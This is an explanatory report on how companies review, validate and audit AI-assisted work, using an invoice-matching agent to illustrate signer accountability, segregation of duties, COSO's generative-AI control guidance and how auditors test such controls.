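# Where the review of AI-assisted work fits in company controls and internal audit

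## How companies review work and what AI changes

AI-assisted work is any document, calculation, decision, transaction or piece of code that an AI system has wholly or partly produced. Output review means checking a single piece of that work before anyone uses it. For example, a lawyer reads the drafted clause, a programmer reads the generated code, or an accountant compares the proposed entry with the invoice behind it. Companies checked work long before AI. Managers sign it off, accountants run controls over the books, specialists test the mathematical models that banks use, and internal auditors tell the board whether the checking works. A control is a defined step to prevent or detect errors, with an owner and a record that it was done. Companies that use AI need to decide how to divide the new checking among these people, and which of them should hold the evidence before the company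 decides to check less.

### Two thousand invoices

Paying suppliers is a good example of the problem. Matching supplier invoices to purchase orders is a common use of generative AI, according to *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026), guidance written for COSO, a joint body of five accounting and audit associations.

Suppose a company receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month. For each invoice, an AI agent (a system that carries out several steps on its own) looks for the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy and at what price. The agent compares the supplier, quantity and price on the two documents, then drafts the accounting entry, which records a cost on one side and a debt to the supplier on the other. If 2% of the matches are wrong, there are 40 wrong matches a month, mixed in with 1,960 correct ones.

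A wrong match may not look odd. Suppose a trucking firm bills $4,800 for deliveries to the warehouse. The company has two open orders with that firm for $4,800 each, one for the warehouse and one for a building project, and the agent picks the project. The supplier and amount are correct, and the entry balances. But the project now appears to cost $4,800 too much and the warehouse $4,800 too little, and when the firm bills for the project, that order will no longer be open. Other mistakes can lose money directly. For example, a supplier may send the same invoice twice and the agent may match each copy to a different open order, so the company pays twice.

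### Checking the output, validating the system, auditing the checks

"Checking the AI" can mean three quite different activities, and much confusion comes from treating one as a substitute for another.

In output review, a clerk opens the trucking firm's invoice, finds the delivery address, sees that the match is wrong and corrects that one entry. In validation, people who did not build the agent test whether it is fit for its intended use. They might run it on 500 old invoices whose correct orders they already know, count the mistakes, and decide whether the company can accept that error rate. In an audit, someone independent of the operation examines the checking itself. An auditor might check whether the clerk really opened the invoices, whether anyone recorded the corrections, and whether the validators' 500 invoices resembled the ones the company now receives.

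A validation report can show that the agent is 98% accurate, but it does not identify this month's 40 errors. A diligent clerk may correct all 40, but the company learns nothing about the agent from this if nobody counts the corrections. An auditor can find the procedure in good order without correcting any entries.

The professional bodies separate validation from audit in roughly this way, though some do so less firmly. According to *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, the internal audit standards require auditors to assess whether the company identifies, manages and reports its significant risks, but not to validate AI models technically. ICAEW also wants auditors to examine how staff review, challenge and approve what the systems produce. The accounting firm EY assigns model testing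 to risk and compliance staff, but its *How internal audit can govern AI risks and promote compliance* also suggests that internal auditors audit the AI systems and products themselves. Auditors who do this may well repeat some of the validators' tests.

### Preparer, reviewer, approver

The accounts department traditionally divides work among three roles. A preparer does the work, a reviewer checks it against the supporting documents, and an approver authorizes its use and answers for it afterwards. The recorded approval is called the sign-off. Before the department used the agent, a clerk prepared the matches, a manager reviewed them, and the financial controller, who runs the company's accounting, approved the month's entries. Now the agent prepares the matches and the clerk reviews them.

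Several people are involved because of segregation of duties, the rule that whoever does or configures something may not also approve it. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, written by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) for federal agencies, separates the duties of authorizing a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling any assets involved. A clerk who could invent a supplier, record its invoice and release the payment could steal money without an accomplice. GAO concedes that the rule cannot stop two employees who collude, and that a small office may need other safeguards.

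AI adds configuring the agent to the list of duties. An administrator in the finance systems team might set the confidence level above which the agent posts an entry with no human check. If that administrator also approved entries, they could clear a month-end backlog by lowering the threshold and then approving the result. Emett therefore recommends that companies separate the power to change an AI system's settings from the authority to review or approve its output. The agent itself can also hold too many duties. GAO's rule is meant to keep any one individual from controlling every key part of a transaction, but a company that let one agent match, post and pay would give the agent that control, even if its staff kept their own duties separate.

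A preventive control stops an error before it takes effect, as when the clerk corrects a match before the entry reaches the books. A detective control finds the error later, perhaps when a project manager complains about a trucking bill. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-effective.

### The three lines and the board

Clerks, managers and controllers all belong to the operation they check. Larger companies add people who are further removed from it, and the usual model of these roles has three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, published the model in 2020 as a revision of the older Three Lines of Defense. People in first-line roles, including support staff, deliver the company's products and services and manage the risks of doing so. People in second-line roles provide expertise,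 monitoring and challenge on risk-related matters such as legal compliance or information security. Both groups are part of management, while internal audit, the third line, is independent of it. The governing body, normally the board of directors, sits above all three lines. It delegates authority and resources to management, appoints and dismisses the head of internal audit, and answers to the owners and other stakeholders.

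Independence separates the third line from the second. According to the IIA, even a chief risk officer who reports straight to the board is never fully independent of management, because the officer's advice and testing feed into management's decisions. Internal auditors protect their independence by refusing to make such decisions and by declining to give assurance (an independent conclusion, based on evidence, that something works as claimed) on any activity they have recently run. The IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, an explainer on the 2020 revision, describes second-line staff who set limits and write policy as "in the kitchen making sausages". A risk analyst who chose the agent's confidence threshold would be in the same position, and could hardly give the board an independent opinion of that threshold.

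According to the same explainer, the lines are roles, not departments, so one person may have both first-line and second-line duties. A company would typically divide the duties for the invoices as follows.

| Who | Part in the invoice work | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Raises the purchase order and explains it when a match is in doubt | First line |
| Accounts clerk | Checks the agent's matches | First line |
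| Accounts payable manager | Makes sure the checks happen and keeps the record (the control owner) | First line |
| Finance systems administrator | Configures the agent | First line |
| Financial controller | Approves the month's entries | First line |
| Treasury staff | Release the payments | First line |
| Risk, compliance and validation staff | Set rules for the use of AI, test the agent, challenge the managers | Second line |
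| Internal auditors | Test whether the checks work | Third line |
| External auditors | Give an opinion on the annual accounts | Outside the company |
| Audit committee | Receives the auditors' reports on the board's behalf | Governing body |

The IIA has replaced the 2020 paper with a new version of the model, dated July 8, 2026, in its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the new version keeps the core structure and has more on accountability, independence and coordination. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, the risk management writer Norman Marks complains that the new description of the second line would fit almost anybody with expertise to offer. He points to finance and information security, which run their own processes and also advise and challenge others.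 The complaint applies to the table above. A controller who approves the entries, and whose own staff also test the agent, works in both lines, and labeling the testing "second line" does not make it independent.

### Internal and external audit

Both kinds of auditor may look at the invoices, but for different reasons. Internal auditors work for the company. The IIA's *About the profession frequently asked questions* describe them as part of the organization though independent of the activities they audit, with a scope that takes in operations, compliance and fraud as well as finance. External auditors come from an outside accounting firm and give a yearly opinion on whether the financial statements present the company's position fairly. Under laws such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as IIA Canada's *Elevating Impact across Canada* notes, their work also extends to the controls behind those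 statements. Their main audience is investors and the public, according to The IIA's *Internal Audit and External Audit*, a paper of 2017, whereas internal auditors write for the board and executives. (The same paper finds that external audit offers a company little benefit beyond its opinion, which is perhaps what one would expect from the internal auditors' own association.)

An external auditor may have little interest in the trucking invoice. The error moves $4,800 from one part of the company to another but doesn't change total spending, unless the accounts treat the building project as an asset. Even then, the amount is probably too small to mislead an investor. An internal auditor has more reason to pursue the error, because the weakness that allowed it could also let the company pay a bill twice. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function,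 but private companies are generally not required to have one.

### What changes for the reviewer

These review practices developed around human preparers and predictable software. GAO still advises that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. That is reasonable for software that follows fixed rules, but Emett describes generative AI's output as probabilistic and warns that it can be "confidently wrong". Emett's guidance relies on general characteristics and short illustrative cases and does not measure how often things go wrong, so it is better evidence that these hazards exist than of how large they are. Four of the hazards affect anyone who reviews the work.

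An AI system can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, whereas a human preparer who is out of their depth often leaves traces, such as a blank field or a query in the margin. In one of Emett's cases, a purchasing team used a generative tool to extract discount terms from supplier contracts. A supplier's new template phrased the discount in an unfamiliar way, and the tool wrongly recorded "no discount", which looked like an ordinary entry. In another case, a system recorded expected expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the system stopped recording the monthly cost. A reviewer who read every entry would have found nothing wrong, and the accounting team caught the gap only when it compared the month's totals with what it expected. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, makes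 reviewers more likely to miss such errors.

Volume also makes review harder. If a proper check of one invoice takes three minutes, 2,000 invoices take 100 hours, well over half of one clerk's working month. About one match in fifty would be wrong. If the company grew to 20,000 invoices, the agent could easily handle the increase, but checking its work would take 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time clerks. The company may then doubt that the agent was worth buying. A tired clerk's mistakes are also scattered, whereas one bad setting affects every transaction it applies to. Emett describes a shared accounting center where a wrong currency parameter caused the system to falsely flag a mass of matches as exceptions. People had to clear the false alarms, and the month-end close was delayed by two days.

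AI answers can also vary between runs. Reviewers and auditors often test work by redoing it, and with fixed rules, a second run on the same data should give the same result. But an AI agent may match the trucking invoice to the building project on Monday and to the warehouse on Tuesday. The Tuesday run doesn't show what happened on Monday, and one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Reconstructing a decision therefore requires a record made at the time. For areas of significant impact, Emett's list of what to keep includes the prompts, outputs, model version and parameters.

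Finally, the system may change while the reviewer's instructions stay the same. Many companies rent their AI from a vendor, and Emett warns that models and configurations can change "sometimes without visible notice". In one case, a legal team used an AI tool to find termination clauses in supplier contracts, and an update to the vendor's text-recognition software made the results worse. The team noticed the decline in its quarterly monitoring and restored the old version within 24 hours, but a quarterly check can leave a fault undetected for nearly three months. If an update doubled the invoice agent's error rate to 4%, wrong matches would rise from 40 to 80 a month, and someone would have to count them to notice, because no single entry would reveal the change.

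People who agree on all this still disagree about who should do the checking. One view is that the person who signs for the work should review it, since they will have to answer for it anyway. Another view, found in COSO's guidance, is that the review is an internal control that the company must document and test like any other. Those who draw on banking's rules for models want independent specialists to validate the AI system before anyone uses it. Others want internal audit to provide the assurance, because it is the only function inside the company that does not answer to management. The last view is that other AI systems should do most of the checking, and people should handle only the cases those systems cannot settle.

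## The view that the person who signs for the work should review it

On this view, whoever signs for a document, an accounting entry or a piece of code already has a duty to check it and is accountable if it is wrong, so a company that adopts AI does not need a new kind of reviewer. The duty is the same whether the first draft came from a junior colleague, a spreadsheet or an AI agent. The company's job is to choose signers who understand the work, give them time to check it, and hold them responsible for what they sign.

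People who take this view regard AI as a tool. An accountant is responsible for filing a wrong figure even if it came from a spreadsheet, and few companies have a department for checking spreadsheets. Some regulators reason similarly. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, wants its rules to be neutral about technology. Its *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) sets out an approach under which a firm is responsible for what it sends to the public, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Amazon's senior engineers reached a similar position when they rewrote the job description for the company's programmers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) explains that they expect AI to be central to the work but define the job by its results for customers, the business and the team.

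The signer also tends to know things that an AI specialist does not. A lawyer who has spent a year on a case will notice that a draft brief puts a meeting in the wrong month, but a specialist who has tested the drafting tool on hundreds of other briefs would have no reason to notice the error.

Another argument is that responsibility weakens when several people share it. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes an experiment in which students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening. Reviewing documents is not an emergency, but a clerk who knows that specialists have tested the agent and that auditors will sample the results later may still check a little less,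 and the specialists and auditors may do the same because of the others.

The duty is already written into the rules of several trades, and the details show how much a signature can do.

### A lawyer's signature on a court filing

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI tool to draft a motion for a US federal court. The lawyer reads the draft, looks up the cases it cites, checks the facts against the evidence, then signs and files it. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the signing and filing. According to Crushendo's study guide *Rule 11*, at least one attorney of record must sign every such paper, and the court must strike an unsigned one unless someone promptly corrects the omission. An attorney who presents the paper certifies, among other things, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that evidence supports the factual claims. The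 attorney must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A court can penalize an attorney who breaks the rule, and normally holds the law firm jointly responsible.

In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a client who signs a court paper must, like a lawyer, meet an objective standard of reasonable inquiry, so good faith is not a defense. A publisher of trade directories had accused a competitor of copying, saying that ten false entries it had planted in its own directories appeared in the competitor's. The judge's law clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten entries contained no false information. The same standard suits AI-assisted work, where the signer may sincerely believe a fluent draft that an hour of checking would have shown to be wrong.

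The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' professional duties to generative AI. Under this advisory opinion, lawyers should independently verify a tool's output to an "appropriate degree", which depends on the tool and the task. They must check what they tell a court. But a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. The opinion leaves the signer to judge how much testing is enough.

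Requiring the signer to review the work does not ensure that they read it. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what signing means, and courts have since penalized many who filed citations that an AI tool had invented.

### A principal's approval of a brokerage advertisement

In brokerage, the signer is usually someone other than the author. When an employee drafts an advertisement, perhaps with AI, a registered principal (a supervisor who has passed a licensing examination) must approve it before the firm uses it. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires this approval for most written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm must keep a copy with the dates of use, the principal's name and the date of approval. It must also send some kinds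 of material to FINRA, whose staff check them again.

Messages to 25 or fewer retail investors need no advance approval. They fall under Rule 3110, FINRA's general rule on supervision, which lets firms choose what to review according to risk. The firm must record who reviewed a message, when, and what it did about any serious problem. Under the rule, merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it, and supervisors generally may not supervise their own work. FINRA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Advertising Regulation* explains that existing rules also cover messages from AI chatbots, and that which rule applies depends on the nature of the messages and how many people receive them.

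FINRA's checks provide rare data on work that someone had to sign off. The rules require a qualified principal to approve every communication before the firm files it. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA reviewed 172,898 communications that firms filed after first use and found that 10% broke its standards. Of another 4,501 that firms filed before use, 24% broke them. In all, roughly 18,000 communications failed. For firms in their first year of filing, the failure rate was 69%.

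Nobody counted the drafts that the principals corrected or rejected, so these figures do not give their catch rate, the share of errors that a reviewer finds. The filings are also not a random sample of advertising, and FINRA did not separate AI-generated material from the rest. Still, results varied widely under the same kind of sign-off, and the new firms' record suggests that the signer's knowledge of the rules matters a great deal.

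### Executives' certification of the accounts

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certification for each quarterly and annual report. Each states that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have recently evaluated them and have told the external auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by people with a significant role in those controls. Under Section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report commits a crime.

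Neither officer will ever see the trucking invoice. The clerk checks the match, the controller approves the month's entries, and the controller's totals go into the quarterly report. Many companies ask managers at each level to sign an internal certificate for their own part, and the officers rely on these certificates when they sign. Section 302 also requires the officers to report significant changes in internal controls, and handing 2,000 matches a month to an AI agent could well count as one.

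This complicates the claim that the old duty is enough. A lawyer can personally check a 20-page motion, but a chief financial officer signs for millions of transactions and can only answer for them by knowing that other people's checks work. Congress evidently understood this, since half of the certificate is about controls.

### Approval of a code change

Programmers usually work on a copy of the code. When a change is ready, they open a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the main version. Automated tests run, and a colleague reads the change, asks for corrections and approves it. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, lets a company block any merge that lacks an approval, and does not let authors approve their own pull requests. A company can also set GitHub to cancel an approval if the author changes the code afterwards, which is sensible when an agent can rewrite a file in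 seconds.

AI agents create a gap in this arrangement. If an agent opens the pull request under its own account, the programmer who gave it the task may be able to approve the result. The record would then show an author and a separate reviewer, although only one person had thought about the change. To keep these duties segregated, a company has to treat that programmer as the author.

Programmers still take part in most AI-assisted work at Google. The company said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed it, The Decoder reports. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its source, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found that some parts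 of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". The 88% figure measures involvement, which doesn't necessarily include review. A programmer who redirects an agent halfway through has steered the change but may not have read the final code. The figure also doesn't show how many errors the humans caught.

Elsewhere the approval is often missing. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, an index of how people use such agents, examined 230 agent-written pull requests that established public projects merged between May 7 and June 5, 2026. A human had reviewed 55.7% of them on GitHub. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, a later reading, put the share at 45.5% of 268. The samples are small and Amplifying is still changing what the index covers, so the difference may not be a real decline. Public projects also differ from company code, and someone may have read a change without leaving a review. But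 the median time to merge for OpenAI's Codex was 11 minutes, which leaves little time to read a long change carefully.

The likely reason is that reviewers' time is limited. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google Cloud, found that once AI had sped up the writing of code, reviewing and integrating it became the bottleneck.

One response is to require approval from someone more senior. In March 2026, after four serious failures of Amazon's shopping site in a week, the Financial Times reported that the company would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) traces the report to an internal email from Dave Treadwell, who runs the site's technology. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treadwell also wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the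 most critical parts of the site. But Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It also said that only one of the failures involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. Both accounts could be true if Treadwell proposed the requirement and Amazon never adopted it, so the episode is weak evidence that large companies are turning to senior sign-off.

In the one case that involved AI, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described this as a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. Calling it a user error fits the signer's view, since the engineer chose to act on the advice. The part about its systems fits less well, because Amazon evidently did not think that a more careful engineer was the whole remedy. Senior sign-off is also a problem for this view, because it moves the signature to someone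 with more experience but less knowledge of the particular change, and that knowledge was much of the reason for trusting the signature.

### Whether a signature makes people more careful

The best evidence comes from auditing. British audit partners used to sign a company's audit report in the name of their firm. For financial years beginning on or after April 6, 2008, the law required the lead partner to sign in their own name as well. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared British audits before and after the change, using companies in other countries to account for unrelated trends.

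Four measures of audit quality improved. Companies made fewer unusual accounting adjustments of the kind that can flatter profits, and fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target. Auditors qualified their opinions more often, and share prices responded more strongly to reported earnings, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Audit fees also rose. The partners may have done more work or charged for the added personal risk.

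The change coincided with the financial crisis, which could have made auditors more cautious anyway, and comparisons with other countries only partly account for that. Later studies were less encouraging. Blay and colleagues (2014) found no improvement in audit quality from a Dutch signature requirement. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found little effect when the United States began requiring audit firms to name the partner publicly, though naming a partner on a form is a milder step than requiring a signature.

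Even if the British result is right, it applies more readily to some kinds of AI-assisted work than to others. An audit partner signs a small number of reports a year, in public, after a team has spent weeks on each. A lawyer or a chief financial officer is in a similar position. The result applies less readily to a clerk who approves a hundred invoice matches a day, because nobody outside the department sees the clerk's name and no single approval matters much. None of these studies measured whether signers found errors made by a machine.

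In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from trusting the aid too much. A cockpit warning is far simpler than a legal brief, but the result supports an important part of the view, which is that people check machines better when they expect to answer for accuracy in particular. A company that judges its clerks on speed should therefore expect less benefit from having them sign.

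Holding the signer responsible for an error also depends on someone discovering it. A clerk who approves a wrong match never has to answer for it if nobody finds it. In Amazon's memo, Terkowitz prefers to judge engineers by long-term outcomes but concedes that such outcomes can arrive late and be hard to measure.

### How closely to check

Signers cannot check everything with the same care, and practitioners usually check more closely when the stakes are higher. Hom, a vice president at the insurer MetLife who writes for the internal auditors' magazine, describes this approach in *AI Output* (2026). Hom quickly checks low-stakes internal work, such as a summary of a team discussion or first ideas for the scope of an audit, but always does a full hands-on review of anything that goes to a stakeholder or feeds a key decision or a final audit report.

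For the full review, Hom opens each source the AI cited to confirm that it exists and supports the claim, and verifies any number that will go into a decision or report. Hom also asks the AI to list its assumptions and uncertainties, and sometimes runs the same task in several tools. Opening the source is the strongest of these checks because it relies on evidence from outside the system. An AI tool that gives a wrong answer confidently may be just as wrong about which parts of its answer are uncertain.

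FINRA proposes something similar for brokerage advertising. Its July 2026 notice would end the requirement that a principal approve almost every retail communication in advance, partly because AI can produce so many so quickly. Each firm would write its own procedures for deciding what needs approval before use. The eight factors to consider include the product's complexity, the preparer's qualifications, whether the communication recommends an investment or includes performance figures, and the firm's history of problems. A firm that stopped approving everything would have to train its staff, monitor what they send out, and keep evidence that it had done both. The comment period closed on September 11, 2026.

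FINRA expects no material loss of protection for investors, because the standards for content would stay the same and firms would remain fully responsible. But its figures show that many communications fail those standards even with a principal's approval. If firms stop reviewing some communications in advance, they will have to use monitoring to find the problems that principals would have caught.

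Matching the depth of review to the stakes has a practical weakness too, because work may later be reused for something more important. An analyst might ask an AI tool to summarize 30 supplier contracts for a team meeting and give the summary a quick look, which is reasonable. Two months later, a colleague copies one of its figures into a budget for the board. The colleague assumes someone checked the figure, but the analyst never knew it would matter. To prevent this, the team can mark lightly checked work as unverified and make whoever sends it outside the team responsible for the full check.

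### The signer and the 2,000 invoices

Applying this view to the invoices requires deciding whose signature counts. The controller approves the month's entries but cannot know where the trucking firm made each delivery. The buyer who ordered the deliveries would know at once, but usually sees only the matches that someone has questioned. The clerk has the invoice and some knowledge of the suppliers. A sensible version of the view would have the clerk sign for the individual matches, with the right to ask the buyer, and have the controller sign for the month's totals and for giving the clerk enough time to check the matches.

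A full check of all 2,000 invoices takes 100 hours at three minutes each. If the clerk fully checks only the 300 invoices above $5,000 and glances at the other 1,700 for 20 seconds each, the work takes about 24 hours. But if the 40 wrong matches are spread evenly, only six are among the large invoices. The other 34, including the $4,800 trucking invoice, get a glance. The clerk sees the right supplier and amount on the trucking invoice and approves it.

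An experienced clerk might instead fully check every invoice from a supplier with more than one open order, whatever the invoice's size, because the agent is most likely to pick the wrong order in those cases. If there are 400 such invoices and they contain 30 of the 40 errors, checking them takes about 29 hours and covers five times as many errors as the $5,000 rule did. The signer's knowledge is most useful in choices like this, but the clerk can be sure that the errors are concentrated in these invoices only if someone has recorded and counted the corrections from earlier months.

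## The view that the review is an internal control to be documented and tested

On this view, output review should work like any other control, with a written design, an owner, evidence that each check took place, and someone who tests it from time to time. Suppose that in May the manager of the building project complains about the $4,800 trucking bill, and the controller asks whether anyone checked that match in March. The clerk thinks so, and the system shows the clerk's approval, but it shows the same approval on the other 1,999 matches that month, including any that the clerk clicked past without reading. Someone who holds this view would not count the approval as a review, because the record would look the same if the clerk had checked nothing.

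People who take this view agree that the signer is responsible. But responsibility mostly matters after an error is found, and the company needs to know earlier whether its checks work. The chief financial officer, who certifies the accounts without seeing the clerk at work, has particular reason to want evidence that they do. The clerk also needs a count of past corrections to choose which invoices to check closely. Records of the review supply that count, and they remain when the clerk leaves.

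### COSO's framework and its guidance on AI

COSO, the joint body of accounting and audit associations, published the current version of its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* in 2013. US public companies must judge their financial controls against a recognized framework, and the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing those controls, gives COSO's as an example. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates the auditors of US public companies.)

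The framework has five components, all easy to recognize in the accounts department. The control environment covers authority and competence, such as whether someone is responsible for the invoice agent and whether the clerk knows enough to judge a match. Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, for example when one supplier has two open orders for the same amount. Control activities are the checks themselves. Information and communication includes telling the clerk that a new version of the agent goes live on Monday. Monitoring means finding out later whether the checks still work.

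COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (February 2026), the guidance by Emett and colleagues that supplied several of the cases above, applies these components to generative AI. Its main advice is to treat AI outputs as "claims requiring validation". Before a company pays a supplier, someone checks the supplier's claim against the order and proof of delivery. Someone should also check the agent's statement that an invoice belongs to the building project against evidence before the company relies on it.

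The guidance sorts AI uses into eight capabilities, such as extracting data, processing transactions and making forecasts. The invoice agent has at least two of these, because it reads the invoice and then matches it. *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), a note from the accounting firm KPMG, warns that a company that assesses capabilities separately can miss faults in the handoff between them. For example, the agent might correctly read both addresses on the trucking invoice but pass the billing address to the matching step, which needs the delivery address.

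### When the company relies on the AI

How much evidence a financial control needs depends partly on what COSO calls reliance. Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on AI when management uses its output as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control is well designed or works.

In COSO's example of reliance on AI, a system matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and management approves the entries after looking only at the system's output. In its example without reliance, the AI suggests matches, but the control owner redoes the matching for all or a sample of the items and documents the review and approval.

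Both examples include human approval, so human approval alone does not show whether the control relies on the agent. Suppose the clerk's screen shows the supplier, the amount, the proposed order and a confidence score, all produced by the agent. The clerk relies on the agent if they approve the match from that screen, but not if they open the supplier's invoice and find the order independently.

When a company relies on the AI, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for other financial reporting controls. The company should document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose any sample, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. If the company doesn't rely on the AI, it may need proportionately less evidence.

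The second example is less clear than it looks, because if the clerk redoes 60 of the 2,000 matches, the other 1,940 enter the books unchecked. If 2% of all matches are wrong, the 60 would contain about one error and the rest about 39. The sample is evidence of how well the agent works, but the company still depends on the agent for every match outside it. A cautious company would therefore treat sampling as reliance and keep the fuller evidence. KPMG describes AI reliance as an emerging topic and notes that COSO focuses on what a reliable state requires and does not prescribe how to reach it.

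### Five ways to check the output

COSO lists five methods that a company can combine according to the risk, the purpose of the control, the complexity of the system and the other controls in place.

The first is human review, which can range from redoing every match to sampling the exceptions, the cases the agent marked as doubtful. Reviewing only exceptions is risky because the agent may not have marked the trucking invoice as doubtful, and then the clerk would never see it. The second is performance testing, like the validators' run on 500 old invoices, which should include difficult cases such as two equal orders from one supplier. The third is comparing the output of several AI models, or of an AI model and a fixed-rule program.

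The fourth method, data analytics monitoring, tracks results over time. If the building project normally receives 5% of the month's invoices and suddenly receives 9%, someone looks into it. The fifth is validation by an outside party, which COSO suggests especially for high-risk uses and for systems rented from a vendor.

A performance test or an outside certificate describes the agent as it was on the day of the test. If the vendor updates the model a week later, the certificate may no longer apply, but monitoring might detect the change. Monitoring would not detect a steady 2% error rate that had existed from the start, though, because nothing would have changed.

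All five methods depend on settings that someone can alter, so separating configuration from approval matters here too. In one of COSO's examples, an agent posts a match automatically only when its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match breaks no company policy. All other matches go to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a log entry, and a sample check afterwards.

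COSO also warns of "threshold creep". An administrator facing a backlog might lower the threshold from 98% to 95% in March and to 90% in June. Each change looks small, but by the summer the agent may be posting 1,900 invoices a month without review, up from 1,200. A second approver may object to one of these changes, and an auditor can see all of them together in the log.

### The Disappearing Clause and the Vanishing Accrual

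Two of COSO's cases, both of which appeared briefly above, show how a company can build controls around a known weakness.

In "The Disappearing Clause", the legal team's tool for finding termination clauses was very accurate on clean PDF files but much less so on scanned faxes. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If the tool were right on 98% of clean files and 60% of faxes, and one contract in ten were a fax, its overall accuracy would still be about 94%. The company added a step to identify the document type, sent low-confidence faxes to a person, and required reviewers to confirm each clause before anyone based a legal decision on it. Confirming every clause is the stronger safeguard, because sending low-confidence cases to a person works only if the tool tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The company also had quarterly monitoring as a control, which later caught the vendor's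 faulty update.

In "The Vanishing Accrual", a supplier moved to quarterly billing and the accounting team found the missing cost late, which delayed the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month. (An accrual is an expense recorded before the bill arrives.) The company then added an alert for changes in billing patterns, had the controller review the accrual logic at every close, and set variance thresholds that trigger an investigation.

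To find a missing entry like this one, a reviewer has to start from a separate list of what should be there, such as the suppliers with current contracts.

### How an auditor tests a financial control

Under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a public company's management assesses the company's financial controls every year. Many companies must also get the external auditor's opinion on those controls. Management has to do its own testing, since the PCAOB requires a written statement from management that it did not use the auditor's procedures as a basis for its assessment.

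The auditor starts from the financial statements, identifies the accounts that could contain a material misstatement (one large enough to matter to investors), and chooses the controls that address that risk. One $4,800 invoice would not be material, but all the invoices together might be. If the 2,000 monthly invoices average $3,000, the agent handles $6 million a month, or $72 million a year.

The auditor tests the control's design by asking whether it would work if competent people with the necessary authority carried it out exactly as written. A walkthrough is usually enough for this. The auditor follows an invoice from its arrival to the financial records, using the same documents and systems as the staff and questioning them along the way. Suppose the procedure requires the clerk to compare the supplier, quantity and price with the order. The trucking invoice would pass, because both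 orders are with the same firm for the same amount. A clerk who followed the procedure exactly would approve every error of this kind. The remedy is to add the delivery address to the procedure, since retraining the clerk would not help.

Next, the auditor tests operation, which means finding out whether people carry out the control as designed. AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most. For the invoices, they would look like this:

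1. Inquiry: the auditor asks the clerk how the checks work.
2. Observation: the auditor watches the clerk check some invoices.
3. Inspection: the auditor examines the records of past checks.
4. Re-performance: the auditor independently repeats checks that the clerk has already done.

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, points out that observation is limited because people may behave differently when someone is watching. Inspection may show only that the clerk clicked a button. Re-performance is the most useful of the four for AI-assisted work because the auditor may find a wrong match that the clerk approved. The auditor has to repeat the clerk's comparison with the original documents, since running the agent again would test the agent rather than the clerk's review.

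A control also fails in operation if the person who performs it lacks the authority or competence to do it properly. In one of COSO's examples, an internal audit department used AI to send working papers to reviewers with the right expertise. An incorrect tag sent a control test to a junior employee, and the record would have shown a completed review.

Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor has to test a control directly and may not infer that it is effective from the absence of detected misstatements, so a company can't show that its review works by pointing out that nobody has found any errors. This rule is one of the better arguments for documenting and testing the review as an internal control, because a wrong match that nobody notices leaves the same clean record as a correct one.

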